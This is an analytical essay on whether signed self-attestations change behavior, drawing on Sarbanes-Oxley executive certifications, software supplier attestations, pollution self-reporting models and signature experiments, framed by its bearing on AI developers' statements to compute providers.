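# Do unverified self-attestations change behavior? Evidence from self-certification regimes and its bearing on AI developers' statements to compute providers

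## What a self-attestation is and how it could change behavior

A self-attestation is a signed statement by an organization about its own conduct, condition or intentions. For example, a software company may attest that it follows certain security practices, or the buyer of a sensitive machine tool may declare where it will install the machine and what it will make with it. The recipient, usually a government agency or a business partner, relies on the statement before anyone independent has verified it.

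Three regimes have used self-attestations long enough to leave evidence: the certifications that US executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the attestation form for companies that sell software to US federal agencies, and the end-user statements that exporters collect from buyers of controlled goods. A company that trains frontier AI models (a developer) may do so on chips that another company rents out or hosts (a compute provider), and the provider could ask the developer for a signed statement before a large training run. The usefulness of that statement would depend on whether, and how, signatures have changed behavior elsewhere.

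### Attestations and their neighbors

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard on conformity assessment. *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts its definition of an attestation as a statement, made after a decision, that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. A producer's statement about itself is a first-party attestation, or self-attestation. A purchaser's statement about the producer is a second-party attestation, and an independent outsider's is a third-party attestation, or certification. People often say "self-certification", but standards writers discourage the term because it blurs the line between the company and the certifier, and Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, marks it as deprecated in its entry for *first-party attestation*.

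An audit is an examination that may end in a certificate or a list of failures. "Verification" here means any examination by an independent party of whether a statement is true. A disclosure gives the regulator information that may be embarrassing, such as how many tons of a pollutant a factory released, while an attestation gives only a conclusion, such as that the factory complied with the rules. If the attestation form has no box for "no", an honest violator can only decline to sign.

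Promises are harder to separate from attestations, because many attestations contain them. The Fifth Circuit addressed this problem in *United States v. Shah* (1995). On July 7, 1992, Nitin Shah telephoned a competitor and proposed that they share their bids for a federal contract. The next day he signed a bid form certifying that he had not disclosed his prices and would not do so before the award. He disclosed them to the competitor on July 15. The form's statement about his past conduct was therefore true when he signed, and Shah argued that a prediction cannot be false when someone makes it. The court disagreed. It held that breaking a promise is not in itself a false statement, but that a person who makes a promise while intending to break it misrepresents their present intention. The U.S. Department of Justice's *False Statements as to Future Actions*, an archived page for prosecutors,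 adopts the same rule.

Statements of intention are therefore hard to prosecute as false statements. A signer who meant to comply in March but changed course in June has not lied, so a prosecutor needs evidence of what the signer intended in March. In Shah's case, that evidence was a telephone call the day before. A statement of present fact ("we have done this test") is easier to disprove.

### Three meanings of "unverified"

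People call attestations unverified in three different situations. In the first, the recipient has the claim examined before acting on it, so the statement is in effect verified. In the second, the recipient relies on the statement at once, but somebody may check it later through an inspection, an investigation or a lawsuit. In the third, nobody ever checks the statement.

When someone relies on a self-attestation, one that an inspector may check next year looks the same as one that nobody will check. The difference matters a great deal to the signer, because the prospect of a later check is what makes lying risky. A regime can also stop checking statements later while keeping the same form. Friedman (2025), in *Trump cyber EO cuts self-attestation requirements*, reported that a June 2025 presidential order removed verification by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, from the attestation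 requirements for software suppliers.

Announcing later checks may not be enough to improve compliance. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, used a field experiment by Norway's environmental agency to separate the effect of announcing more frequent audits from the effect of carrying one out. The announcement did not change companies' compliance, whereas an actual audit substantially raised it afterward. The experiment was small and concerned pollution rules, but it suggests that a legal power to inspect may not have the same effect as an inspection.

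Self-attestation can still be reasonable where little is at stake. NIST recommends that federal agencies accept a supplier's own attestation unless a risk assessment calls for a second or third party, and that they match the rigor of the method to how critical the product is.

### Liability, records and a named signer

Self-attestations differ mainly in three features. Each self-attestation could change behavior by deterring lies, making the signer look into the facts, driving some parties away, or supplying evidence later.

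False-statement liability is a legal penalty for the untrue statement itself, on top of any penalty for the conduct it conceals. It exists only where a statute or contract attaches it to the statement. The ISO definition carries a note, reproduced in *Attestation*, a page from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The most direct effect of liability is to deter lies, and it may also drive away companies that cannot honestly sign. Whether it leads signers to check their statements depends on scienter, the state of mind that a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove. The statute in Shah's case punishes only knowing and willful falsehood. Such a rule gives some protection to an executive who never asks, so it can even discourage checking. A rule that also covers reckless statements weakens the incentive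 not to check.

The paper trail is the set of records showing what the signer claimed, the basis for the claim, and what the signer knew. NIST calls such records artifacts and distinguishes low-level ones, such as log entries, threat models and vulnerability scans, from the high-level summaries that the producer derives from them. A company with a duty to keep records has to do some checking, since it cannot easily file a scan report without running a scan. The duty may also deter lies, because an employee who has seen the scan would know if the form was false. However, the producer keeps the low-level records, and NIST advises agencies that want supporting evidence to request the high-level kind, so the records most likely to expose a false statement stay with the company that made it.

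A named signatory is an identified person who signs a statement and can be held personally accountable for it. The argument for naming one is that the interests of a company and its managers can differ. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) point out in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that managers who own a small share of a company may break the law to enrich themselves even when the company loses by it. A fine on the company then falls mostly on other people. A personal penalty falls on the signatory, who may respond by asking questions or collecting sub-certifications (internal statements from subordinates) before signing. The signatory may also refuse, which either stops the false statement or leads the company to find someone more willing to sign. If the statement is investigated later, investigators know whose knowledge they need to reconstruct.

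The features depend on each other. A named signatory who faces no liability risks only their reputation. Even with liability, a prosecutor has to guess what the signatory knew if there are no records.

### What a new duty can produce

Suppose a software supplier must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication to protect the systems on which it builds its product. It may install the protection, which is real change. It may rewrite a policy manual, or read the requirement so narrowly that its existing practice passes, which is change on paper only. It may stop selling to customers who ask for the form, which is exit. Or it may sign and do nothing, which is false signing. Different companies can respond to the same requirement in any of these ways. All but exit leave the same signed form in the customer's file, so we can learn almost nothing about companies' conduct from a high rate of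 signing.

Exit, where a company leaves rather than attest, is the hardest effect to judge. It helps if the companies that leave are untrustworthy, but does harm if they are small, honest suppliers that cannot afford the paperwork. Exit also does not reduce the overall risk if companies continue the same risky activity with a customer that requires no attestation.

Research on pollution gives some indication of who follows through on a commitment to self-regulate. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. *Coming Clean and Cleaning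 Up* (Toffel and Short) found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer accidental toxic releases on average, but the evidence for this held only among those with clean histories. These commitments were voluntary, so better facilities may have been more likely to make them. Even so, the findings give little support to the hope that a signature will reform the worst performers.

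### The arithmetic of a signature

The effect of a signature is the difference in behavior between people who have a duty and sign for it and people who have the same duty but don't sign. Comparing signers with people who have no duty at all would also attribute the effect of the duty itself to the signature.

A simple model separates the signature's effect from that of the underlying rule. Suppose a company saves C by not complying, and with probability p it is caught and pays a penalty V. If it cares only about money, it cheats when C is greater than pV. This reasoning is standard in the economics of law enforcement, and *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts from an equivalent condition. A signature adds a penalty S for the false statement and may change the probability of detection from p to p'. The company then cheats when C is greater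 than p'(V + S).

Take invented figures: C is $1 million, V is $2 million, S is $3 million, p is 10% and p' is 15%.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty on detection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty without a signature | 10% | $2m | $0.20m |
| Signature, detection unchanged | 10% | $5m | $0.50m |
| Signature, detection rises | 15% | $5m | $0.75m |
| Signature, detection at break-even | 20% | $5m | $1.00m |
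| Signature, detection falls | 4% | $5m | $0.20m |

The signature nearly quadruples the expected penalty, from $0.2 million to $0.75 million, but cheating is still profitable unless the chance of detection reaches 20%. Because compliance costs vary, the signature does change the incentive for some companies. Those that would save between $0.2 million and $0.75 million by cheating now do better by complying. Companies with the highest compliance costs still have a reason to cheat.

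The same calculation can lead the company to leave the business. Suppose it earns $0.6 million from the business before compliance costs or penalties. If no signature is required, its best option is to cheat and keep $0.4 million after the expected penalty. If it must sign, it would lose $0.15 million on average by cheating and $0.4 million by complying, so it leaves.

The last row of the table matters because signing can lower the chance of detection. In the self-policing study, Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had made the commitment. If a recipient checks less because it has a signed form, and the chance of detection drops from 10% to below 4%, the expected penalty for cheating is lower than it was with no signature.

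Detection can also rise, but probably not because official supervisors read the forms. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators often detected the fraud, rather than the more obvious candidates: investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Access to information and monetary rewards both significantly affected whether someone came forward. Shah's case fits this pattern. The statement he signed supplied the wording of the charge, but prosecutors learned of the scheme because the competitor he had telephoned reported him.

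There is a deeper objection, which is that a penalty for lying may change only the lie. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modeled a company that chooses both how much to pollute and how much pollution to report. It pays a certain fine on the excess it admits. If the regulator discovers that it has under-reported, it pays the rest of that fine plus a separate penalty for the false report. Now let the fine be a constant amount t for each unit of excess pollution. The company cuts pollution until the cost of cutting one more unit equals the fine it would otherwise face, weighted by the chances of being caught and not caught under-reporting:

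marginal cost of control = p·t + (1 − p)·t = t

Under these assumptions, a higher penalty for lying makes the company report more honestly but doesn't change how much it pollutes. Harford found that under some other assumptions about fines and detection, a higher penalty for under-reporting can even increase pollution.

This result holds only if a company can admit part of its violation and pay the penalty for that part. If the company reports exactly the permitted amount, the two penalties merge into one expected penalty for violating, and the penalty for lying affects conduct again. An attestation that only a compliant company can truthfully sign puts the signer in roughly that position, so the sum p'(V + S) is a fair first model of it. A form that lets the signer list its exceptions is closer to Harford's main case, so it should make reports more truthful but perhaps not increase compliance.

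Kaplow and Shavell reach a related conclusion with a different model, in which a violator who confesses is certain to pay a sum equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. The same people commit the harmful act as before, but the authority saves the money it would have spent examining those who confess. Most attestation schemes do not offer violators this option. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (Salas 2019) shows that when a scheme cannot induce truthful reports, penalizing detected lies can still bring conduct closer to the social optimum. Theory therefore supports S, as long as there is some monitoring.

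Raising V instead has mixed effects. In Harford's model with the constant fine rate, a heavier fine reduces pollution but, under a mild condition on costs, also increases the amount that the company conceals. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, find that when companies must report on themselves, lower fines for noncompliance can, under plausible conditions, increase compliance.

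The inequality omits several factors. S cannot exceed what the signer can pay, so it adds no deterrence for a company that V would already bankrupt. S also applies only if someone proves the required state of mind. If prosecutors manage that in half of the detected cases, the expected penalty in the example drops from $0.75 million to about $0.53 million. Polinsky and Shavell survey extensions of the basic theory, including legal errors, conflicts between principals and agents, mistaken beliefs about the odds, and social norms. Norms could make the signature more effective, since some people will not sign a falsehood even when they would gain from it.

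### Why the evidence is hard to read

New attestation duties are seldom introduced without other reforms. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced executive certifications along with new rules for auditors, boards and analysts, so a change in company accounts after 2002 could have come from any of them. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Act in *SOX after Ten Years*. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), they found it analytically difficult to show that the Act as a whole had been beneficial. Showing that the certifications alone were beneficial would be harder still. Gow, Larcker and Reiss (2016), in *Causal Inference in Accounting Research*, observe more generally that the vast majority of accounting papers draw causal conclusions from observational data despite the well-known difficulties, and that newer quasi-experimental methods also rest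 on strong assumptions.

The record also becomes misleading if the least compliant companies stop signing, because average compliance among signers rises even though no company's compliance has improved.

Datasets include only the false statements that someone detected, so the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. Researchers usually can't separate the two, but Dyck and colleagues found a way to estimate the chance of detection for corporate fraud. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following the Enron scandal of 2001, new auditors, journalists and short-sellers scrutinized its former clients, which made up about a fifth of large US listed companies. If those clients had previously been no more fraudulent than other companies (earlier studies found no difference in audit quality), the extra frauds found among them show how many normally go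 undetected. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share is probably lower, because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. These figures imply that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged misconduct, mostly settled out of court, so the estimate does not establish intent.

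A detection rate that low can hide whether an attestation duty works. If a new duty halved the share of companies making false statements, from 10% to 5%, and its paper trail doubled detection from one third to two thirds, the recorded rate would stay at 3.3% and the duty would appear to have done nothing. If a duty left lying unchanged but led inspectors to relax, recorded cases would fall, and its sponsors could present that as progress. Large listed companies also have investors and lawyers with money to gain from exposing them, so false statements that fewer people have a reason to test, such as those about internal security practices, may well go undetected more often.

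The solution is to check signers whether or not anyone suspects them, and to compare the findings with what the signers reported. Telle had such data from Norway, where on-site audits found more violations than companies' own audits did.

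## Named signatories in the Sarbanes-Oxley executive certifications

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and the finance chief of listed US companies to each sign for every annual and quarterly report, with prison as a possible penalty for signing a false one. These companies already had a legal duty to file accurate reports, so the certifications are a good place to look for the effect of a named signatory. But researchers have had no audits like Norway's to work with, and have relied instead on share prices and statistical traces of manipulation in the accounts.

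### What the two executives certify

The Act contains two certifications, in sections 302 and 906. Under section 302, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 7241*, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing whose absence would make it misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

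On its own, this wording would protect an executive who never asks questions.

Other parts of the certification make it harder for officers to stay ignorant. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, put section 302 into effect in August 2002 with a rule titled *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*. Under this rule, the officers also certify that they are responsible for maintaining the company's internal controls and regularly evaluating whether they work. Internal controls are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a second signature on large payments. An executive who had never evaluated these controls would know that this part of the certification was false. LaPlume's *Summary of SEC Final Rules on CEO/CFO Certifications of Disclosure* explains that the officers must also certify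 that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

Section 906 has simpler wording and harsher consequences. According to vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, the officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. This certification is not limited to what the officers know, but the criminal penalties apply only if they knew the report fell short. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350* lists a maximum fine of $1 million and 10 years in prison for an officer who knowingly certifies such a report, and $5 million and 20 years for one who does so willfully. The section does not explain how a willful false certification differs from a knowing one.

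| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the report | No material untruth or misleading omission | Full compliance with the reporting law |
| Limited to what the signer knows | Yes | No |
| Claims about internal controls | Yes | No |
| Criminal penalty in the section itself | None | Up to $1m and 10 years (knowing) or $5m and 20 years (willful) |

Neither criminal penalty covers an officer who was merely reckless, but civil liability can. Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* notes that serious deficiencies in a company's disclosure controls (the procedures for getting information into its reports) would support an allegation of recklessness, which is enough for a civil securities fraud claim. The SEC has said it could act against a company with inadequate disclosure controls even if nothing the company published was wrong. An executive who avoids bad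 news may therefore reduce the risk of prison while increasing the risk of a civil case.

The SEC expected certification to take little work. GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), a review of the rule by Congress's audit office, gives the SEC's estimate that about 20,000 companies would spend an average of five hours and $1,125 on each report, or $68.6 million in total. Five hours is enough to read a report and question the people who wrote it, but not to re-examine a large company's accounts. The estimate excludes the separate internal control reports under section 404. The SEC considered the benefits of certification significant but hard to quantify.

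### How signatories protect themselves

The chief executive of a company with forty divisions cannot check the figures personally, so companies use sub-certification, in which the people who can check them formally vouch for them. By August 9, 2002, five days before the first large batch of certifications fell due, *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that lower-level officers could take part in affirming the results. Griffin (2003), a submission to the SEC by a management professor at the University of California, Davis, lists the report in a chronology of news headlines.

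In a typical arrangement, divisional finance managers each sign a statement that their division's figures are accurate and that they have reported every control weakness and fraud they know about. Regional managers collect these statements and sign their own. The chief financial officer and chief executive sign last, once all the earlier statements are on file.

This could improve the accounts in two ways. It puts a direct question to someone who may know the answer, at a fixed time each quarter. It also makes silence riskier for a manager who knows about a problem, because their signature will be on file if the problem comes out later. The duty to tell auditors about even small frauds gives top executives a reason to ask specific questions rather than collect general assurances.

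Sub-certifications also have legal value to the executives even if they uncover nothing. Section 906 punishes only knowingly false certifications, so clean statements from forty divisions are evidence that the chief executive did not know of a problem. Because a statement reporting a problem would be evidence that the chief executive did know, a manager with bad news may come under pressure to keep it out of writing. An internal form with no space for exceptions has the same flaw as an attestation that gives the signer no way to answer "no".

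Liability is also weaker further down the company, where more of the knowledge is. The penalties in section 906 apply only to the statements that accompany reports to the SEC, so they do not cover a division manager who signs a false internal statement. That manager may still lose their job or face charges for taking part in the underlying fraud.

### The oath of August 2002

On June 27, 2002, before the Act passed and after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Hirtle (2003) explains in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* that executives had to use the SEC's exact wording or explain under oath why they could not, so they could decline to certify without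 lying. The order specified no penalty for lying, though the ordinary civil and criminal penalties of securities law presumably applied.

Researchers could in principle have compared companies just above the revenue threshold with those just below it, but the certification requirement separated the two groups for only a few weeks. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley on July 25, and by August 29 the requirement covered all listed companies. Executives of smaller companies could anticipate this and had reason to prepare.

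The order also covered annual reports for 2001, which most of the companies had already filed, so an oath in August could only lead executives to check and correct old figures. It could not have made anyone more careful when writing the reports.

A few companies did correct their figures around the deadline. According to Griffin's chronology, the advertising group Interpublic restated five years of earnings on August 14 after finding $68.5 million in charges it had not properly expensed. Bristol-Myers and Household International were named in the next day's headlines among the companies disclosing accounting problems under pressure from the SEC. August 14 was also an ordinary deadline for quarterly reports, so some corrections would have appeared anyway. Griffin acknowledges that the first certifications did not produce the flood of restatements some might have predicted.

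Many executives had trouble with the form. Of the 947 companies, 695 had a due date of August 14. Griffin counts 631 that met the deadline and 64 that did not, many of which had received extensions. By the end of August 15, only 334 certifications fully met the requirement, and the rest needed more analysis or information.

Later counts suggest that the figure of 334 mostly reflected problems with paperwork, rather than executives who could not vouch for their accounts. The SEC announced on August 20 that its staff had finished processing the statements, and according to a headline the next day, 16 of 691 companies had yet to certify. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, searched company filings through the end of 2002 and found 833 statements from companies with usable share-price data. Of these, 816 followed the SEC's wording exactly, 12 had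 errors such as a missing signature, and 5 explained why the executives could not certify.

Almost everyone signed, and investors learned little from the refusals. According to Hirtle, every company that missed the certification deadline was already in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicized accounting problems.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If the rate was similar in 2002, around 80 of the 833 companies were committing fraud, but only five said under oath that they could not certify. The comparison is rough, because the estimate counts alleged misconduct and some executives may not have known about problems in their companies. Still, the oath is unlikely to have exposed most of the existing fraud.

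### What investors made of the signatures

Most research on the 2002 order uses event studies, which measure a share's abnormal return, the difference between its actual return on a given day and the return predicted from its usual relationship to the market. If investors learn something reassuring from a signature, the share price should rise when the executive signs.

This tests whether the signature gave investors new information, not whether it changed what executives did. If all executives cleaned up their accounts in July because of the order, and investors expected them to, share prices would not move on the day of signing even though the order had worked. Prices could also rise because investors were relieved to see a signature on accounts that had been accurate all along.

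Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 companies with the August 14, 2002 deadline in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, which first circulated that year. They found no significant price reaction, whether or not a company certified. Haslem's explanation, reported by Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". He also concluded that certification imposed a cost without much benefit, but share prices in August 2002 are weak evidence for that, because the benefits could include better accounts in later years.

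Griffin and Lont, whose study *Taking the Oath* accompanied Griffin's submission, came to a different conclusion. They thought that nobody could say in advance whether certification would be good or bad news for a particular company, so they measured the size of price movements and ignored their direction:

standardized movement = |company's return − market's return| ÷ the usual variability of such movements

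They calculated this for 645 companies and compared the certifications with the same companies' equivalent filings in 1995–2001. The measure rose by 0.224 from the day before certification to the day of certification, compared with 0.099 for the earlier filings. The increase came mainly from the 196 companies that filed on August 14, for which it was 0.528. For the other 445 it was 0.110, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share prices of companies certifying on August 14 moved an average of 2.55% relative to the market, up or down, compared with 1.48% for companies filing on that date in earlier years.

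Griffin and Lont blame the disagreement on the design of the earlier paper. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared companies that had certified with those that had not, but most of the others were just late and would certify soon. Their share prices could already have reacted to other companies' signatures. Bhattacharya and colleagues also judged whether a day was unusual against an average that included the days around certification, which makes a real effect harder to see, and they did not adjust for earnings announcements, some of which fell on the days in question. Even so, one of their tests showed significantly higher volatility for companies that certified on August 14.

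These are reasonable criticisms, but the result in *Taking the Oath* appears on only one date, so it could come from something else that happened that day. Once the regression controlled for other factors, certifications on August 14 were associated with larger price movements, while certifications on other days were associated with slightly smaller movements than usual. Adjusting for movements within each industry weakened the August 14 result, which then missed the conventional 5% threshold (p = 0.060). The passage of Sarbanes-Oxley on July 25 had a larger effect than the August 14 certifications, but the Act contained much more than certifications.

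Larger price movements may also reflect uncertainty rather than confidence. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification and the related provisions would cost, especially for smaller companies. He warned that if this uncertainty persisted, companies would have to pay more to raise capital. He expected more credible accounts to reduce volatility over the longer term.

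When Griffin and Lont repeated the earlier paper's tests of price direction, they did find significant abnormal returns on some certification days. The returns were positive on August 8 and 14 and negative on August 12 and 13. These changes in direction within a week make it doubtful that the signatures caused the returns.

Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a clearer effect by looking at a single industry. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans and trading positions, so they might learn more from a sworn statement about a bank than from one about a retailer. She studied 40 of the 44 bank holding companies under the order, excluding the four whose main business was not commercial banking. She used data from January to mid-May 2002 to estimate how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of bank shares, and then looked for abnormal returns.

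The announcements of the order in May and June had no significant effect. The certifications themselves produced a more complicated pattern:

| Banks and dates | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| All banks, on their own certification day | 0.2% to 0.3%, not significant |
| Banks certifying by August 9, on their own day | 0.8% to 1.0% |
| The first two banks to certify, on July 31 | 2.2% to 2.45% |
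| Banks that had not yet certified, on July 31 | 0.45% to 0.75% |
| All banks, July 31 and their own day combined | 0.85% to 1.0% |
| The 25 next-largest banks, outside the order | No significant effect |

Hirtle suggests that when the first two banks signed, investors concluded that the rest would too, so the later signatures were no longer news. Her best check is a comparison with 25 banks that the order did not cover. Their shares showed no significant gain on the same days, which makes a general rise in bank shares a less likely explanation. Many banks also filed quarterly reports on the day they certified, and those reports could have moved their shares, but the 15 banks that filed on a different day gained at least as much.

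The finding still depends heavily on the returns on July 31, which Hirtle added to her measure after seeing that the first banks to sign had gained most. She also dropped three banks from the combined figures because other news had affected their shares. That news included an international rescue package for Brazil on August 8, which may also help explain the positive returns that Griffin and Lont found for companies certifying that day.

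Hirtle also found preliminary evidence that analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings varied less in the year after certification. Better accounts could explain this, but so could a calmer economy. Federal examiners already spot-checked the banks' figures, so if the executives' signatures did reassure investors, they did so for figures that were already partly verified.

Two papers report gains across industries. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that companies whose executives certified had positive abnormal returns on average, and attributed them to more credible disclosure. Bai and colleagues also report large positive returns, but their numbers are hard to accept. If certification had no effect, their test statistic should average zero with a standard deviation of one; they report an average of 125 and a standard deviation of 572. The formula as printed divides by a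 variance instead of its square root, which would inflate the values. The five companies that said they could not certify also had a higher average (151) than the 816 that certified correctly (127), though five is too few to show a reliable difference. Bai and colleagues' count of statements is more useful than their price results.

### Whether the accounts improved

Company accounts offer a more direct test of behavior. Researchers often look at accruals, the adjustments that make accounting profit differ from cash received. For example, a company records a sale before the customer pays and estimates how many customers never will. Because this estimate requires judgment, a manager who wants a higher profit can assume that fewer customers will default. Researchers calculate the accruals a similar company would normally have and treat the rest, called abnormal accruals, as a sign of manipulation.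 The sign is imperfect because an honest company can have an unusual year.

Some executives certified their accounts before the law required it. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* found that companies with voluntary certifications were less likely to inflate their earnings. Honest executives may be more willing to sign, so this does not show that signing made them honest. A mandatory certification also loses most of its value as a signal, because dishonest executives sign too.

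*Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?* (Mastrolia, 2009) compared abnormal accruals in quarterly reports before and after the mandatory certifications took effect. Reporting quality improved at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively before the Act and worsened at companies that had done little of it. Mastrolia suggests that certification may be more effective at constraining the worst offenders. That would contrast encouragingly with the pollution studies, in which facilities with poor records were the least likely to follow through on their commitments. However, those commitments were voluntary, whereas executives had to certify and risked prison.

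Regression to the mean is a less encouraging explanation for the pattern. Suppose abnormal accruals average 5 on some scale, and half of any company's distance from that average is luck that will not recur. Companies that scored 9 before the Act will average 7 afterward, and companies that scored 1 will average 3, even if no executive changes anything. The worst companies will appear to improve and the best will appear to get worse, as Mastrolia found. To rule this out, a study would need to show that companies moved toward the average more in 2002 than in years without a new law.

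Using quarterly reports helps with another objection, that the Act also changed auditing. Auditors examine annual accounts in full but only review quarterly ones, so stricter audits should have affected the quarterly figures less. They could still have had some effect, because a manager who expects a tougher audit in December has less reason to inflate profits in June. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, and the scandals would have made managers more cautious whether or not they had to sign anything. A study that compares the same companies before and after 2002 cannot separate the effect of certification from these other causes.

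India provides a better comparison. Its Companies Act of 2013 made executives certify annual results but not quarterly ones. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, examined 4,128 listed companies in the two years before and the two years after the change. They measured manipulation by looking for signs that companies had rounded up their profits. A manager whose company has earned 198 million rupees, for example, may be tempted to report 201 million. If many managers do this, too many profit figures will have zero as their second digit and too few will have nine. Under Benford's Law, a pattern found in many large collections of numbers, zero should be the second digit about 12.0% of the time and nine about 8.5%.

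Before the change, annual profits deviated significantly from these proportions, but afterward they did not. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. The same companies produced both sets of figures, so a general change in the economy or in managers' attitudes should have affected both. This makes the comparison the best evidence in this group that certification improved accounts. The paper describes India as a weak enforcement environment, so the effect may not have depended on a high risk of prosecution.

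The comparison still has problems. The Companies Act was a broad rewrite of company law, and other provisions, including new rules for auditors, also mainly affected annual accounts. A deviation that is statistically significant before a change and insignificant after it may not have shrunk by a statistically significant amount. Rounding up is also a small manipulation, and an executive who stops turning 198 into 201 might still hide a large loss.

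Accounts can also become more accurate without managers becoming more honest with investors. Instead of adjusting an estimate, a manager can reach a profit target by postponing research or offering discounts in December to pull sales forward from January. Accountants call this real-activity manipulation. It may harm the company more than an optimistic estimate would, but the accounts record it correctly, so the executive can sign the certification truthfully. If certification leads managers to switch methods, studies of accruals will overstate the improvement in honesty.

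### Charges against signatories

When the SEC has sued executives, it has alleged fraud as well as a false signature. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), an article by the New York law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, cites several complaints from 2006 and 2007. Two alleged that a chief executive, a finance chief and a general counsel had backdated stock options, which means recording an earlier grant date when the share price was lower. Another alleged that a former chief executive, a former controller and a former group vice president had inflated the company's income by manipulating its reserves. General counsels, controllers and group vice presidents do not normally sign the certifications, but the SEC could sue them because it was alleging the underlying fraud.

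Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, private shareholders must present facts that support a strong inference of scienter before their suit can go ahead. Some argued that a section 302 certification was enough, since the executive had vouched for figures that turned out to be wrong. The appeals courts for the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits rejected this argument, according to Carter Ledyard & Milburn. Executives certify every report, so accepting it would have let shareholders infer scienter from almost any accounting error. Shareholders need further evidence, such as a memo or a sub-certification that warned the executive.

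Criminal prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the signer knew the certification was false. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the health-care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Former finance chiefs of the company had pleaded guilty to the fraud and testified against him. In June 2005, an Alabama jury acquitted him on all counts. Jurors do not have to explain their verdicts, and one acquittal is weak evidence of how often other prosecutions would fail. But the case shows that a signature, even with testimony from senior colleagues, may not be enough to prove what the signer knew.

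Section 304 of the Act avoids this difficulty by recovering pay. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses, other incentive pay and profits from selling the company's shares that they received in the 12 months after the original report. The section does not require the misconduct to be their own. Unlike the penalties for knowing falsehood, it therefore gives executives a reason to look for problems, because they can lose money over misconduct they knew nothing about. But because repayment depends on a restatement, executives also have a reason to avoid correcting the accounts once they find an error.

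## Experiments on signatures and honesty pledges

Experiments can separate the effect of a signature or pledge from the effect of a penalty for lying. Researchers give volunteers a chance to earn extra money by lying, randomly select some of them to sign a statement or pledge honesty, and compare how much each group cheats. Liars face no penalty, so any difference between the groups should come from the signature or pledge. Research on Sarbanes-Oxley certifications cannot separate the two effects, because an executive who signs a false certification risks prison.

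### The claim about signing first

The best-known claim of this kind was about where people sign a form. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued that signing makes people think about their own moral standards, so people who signed at the top would have those standards in mind while they filled in the figures. Most forms put the signature last, when anyone who wanted to lie has already done so and found an excuse for it.

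In the paper's first laboratory study, 101 people, mostly students, had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, with $1 for each one solved. They reported their scores and travel costs on a mock tax form. They could apparently overstate both without risk, but a hidden code let the researchers match each form to a worksheet. According to the paper, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so even the paper's own figures do not show that signing at the bottom, the usual place, made people more honest. The second study, with 60 people, reported a similar gap between signing at the top and at the bottom.

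In the third study, a car insurance company asked customers for their current odometer readings. Customers who drive less pay lower premiums, so they had a reason to understate their mileage. All of them signed the sentence "I promise that the information I am providing is true", some at the top of the form and some at the bottom. Across 13,488 forms, those who signed at the top reported driving 2,428 more miles per car, a difference of about 10%. The researchers took the higher mileage as a sign of more honest reporting.

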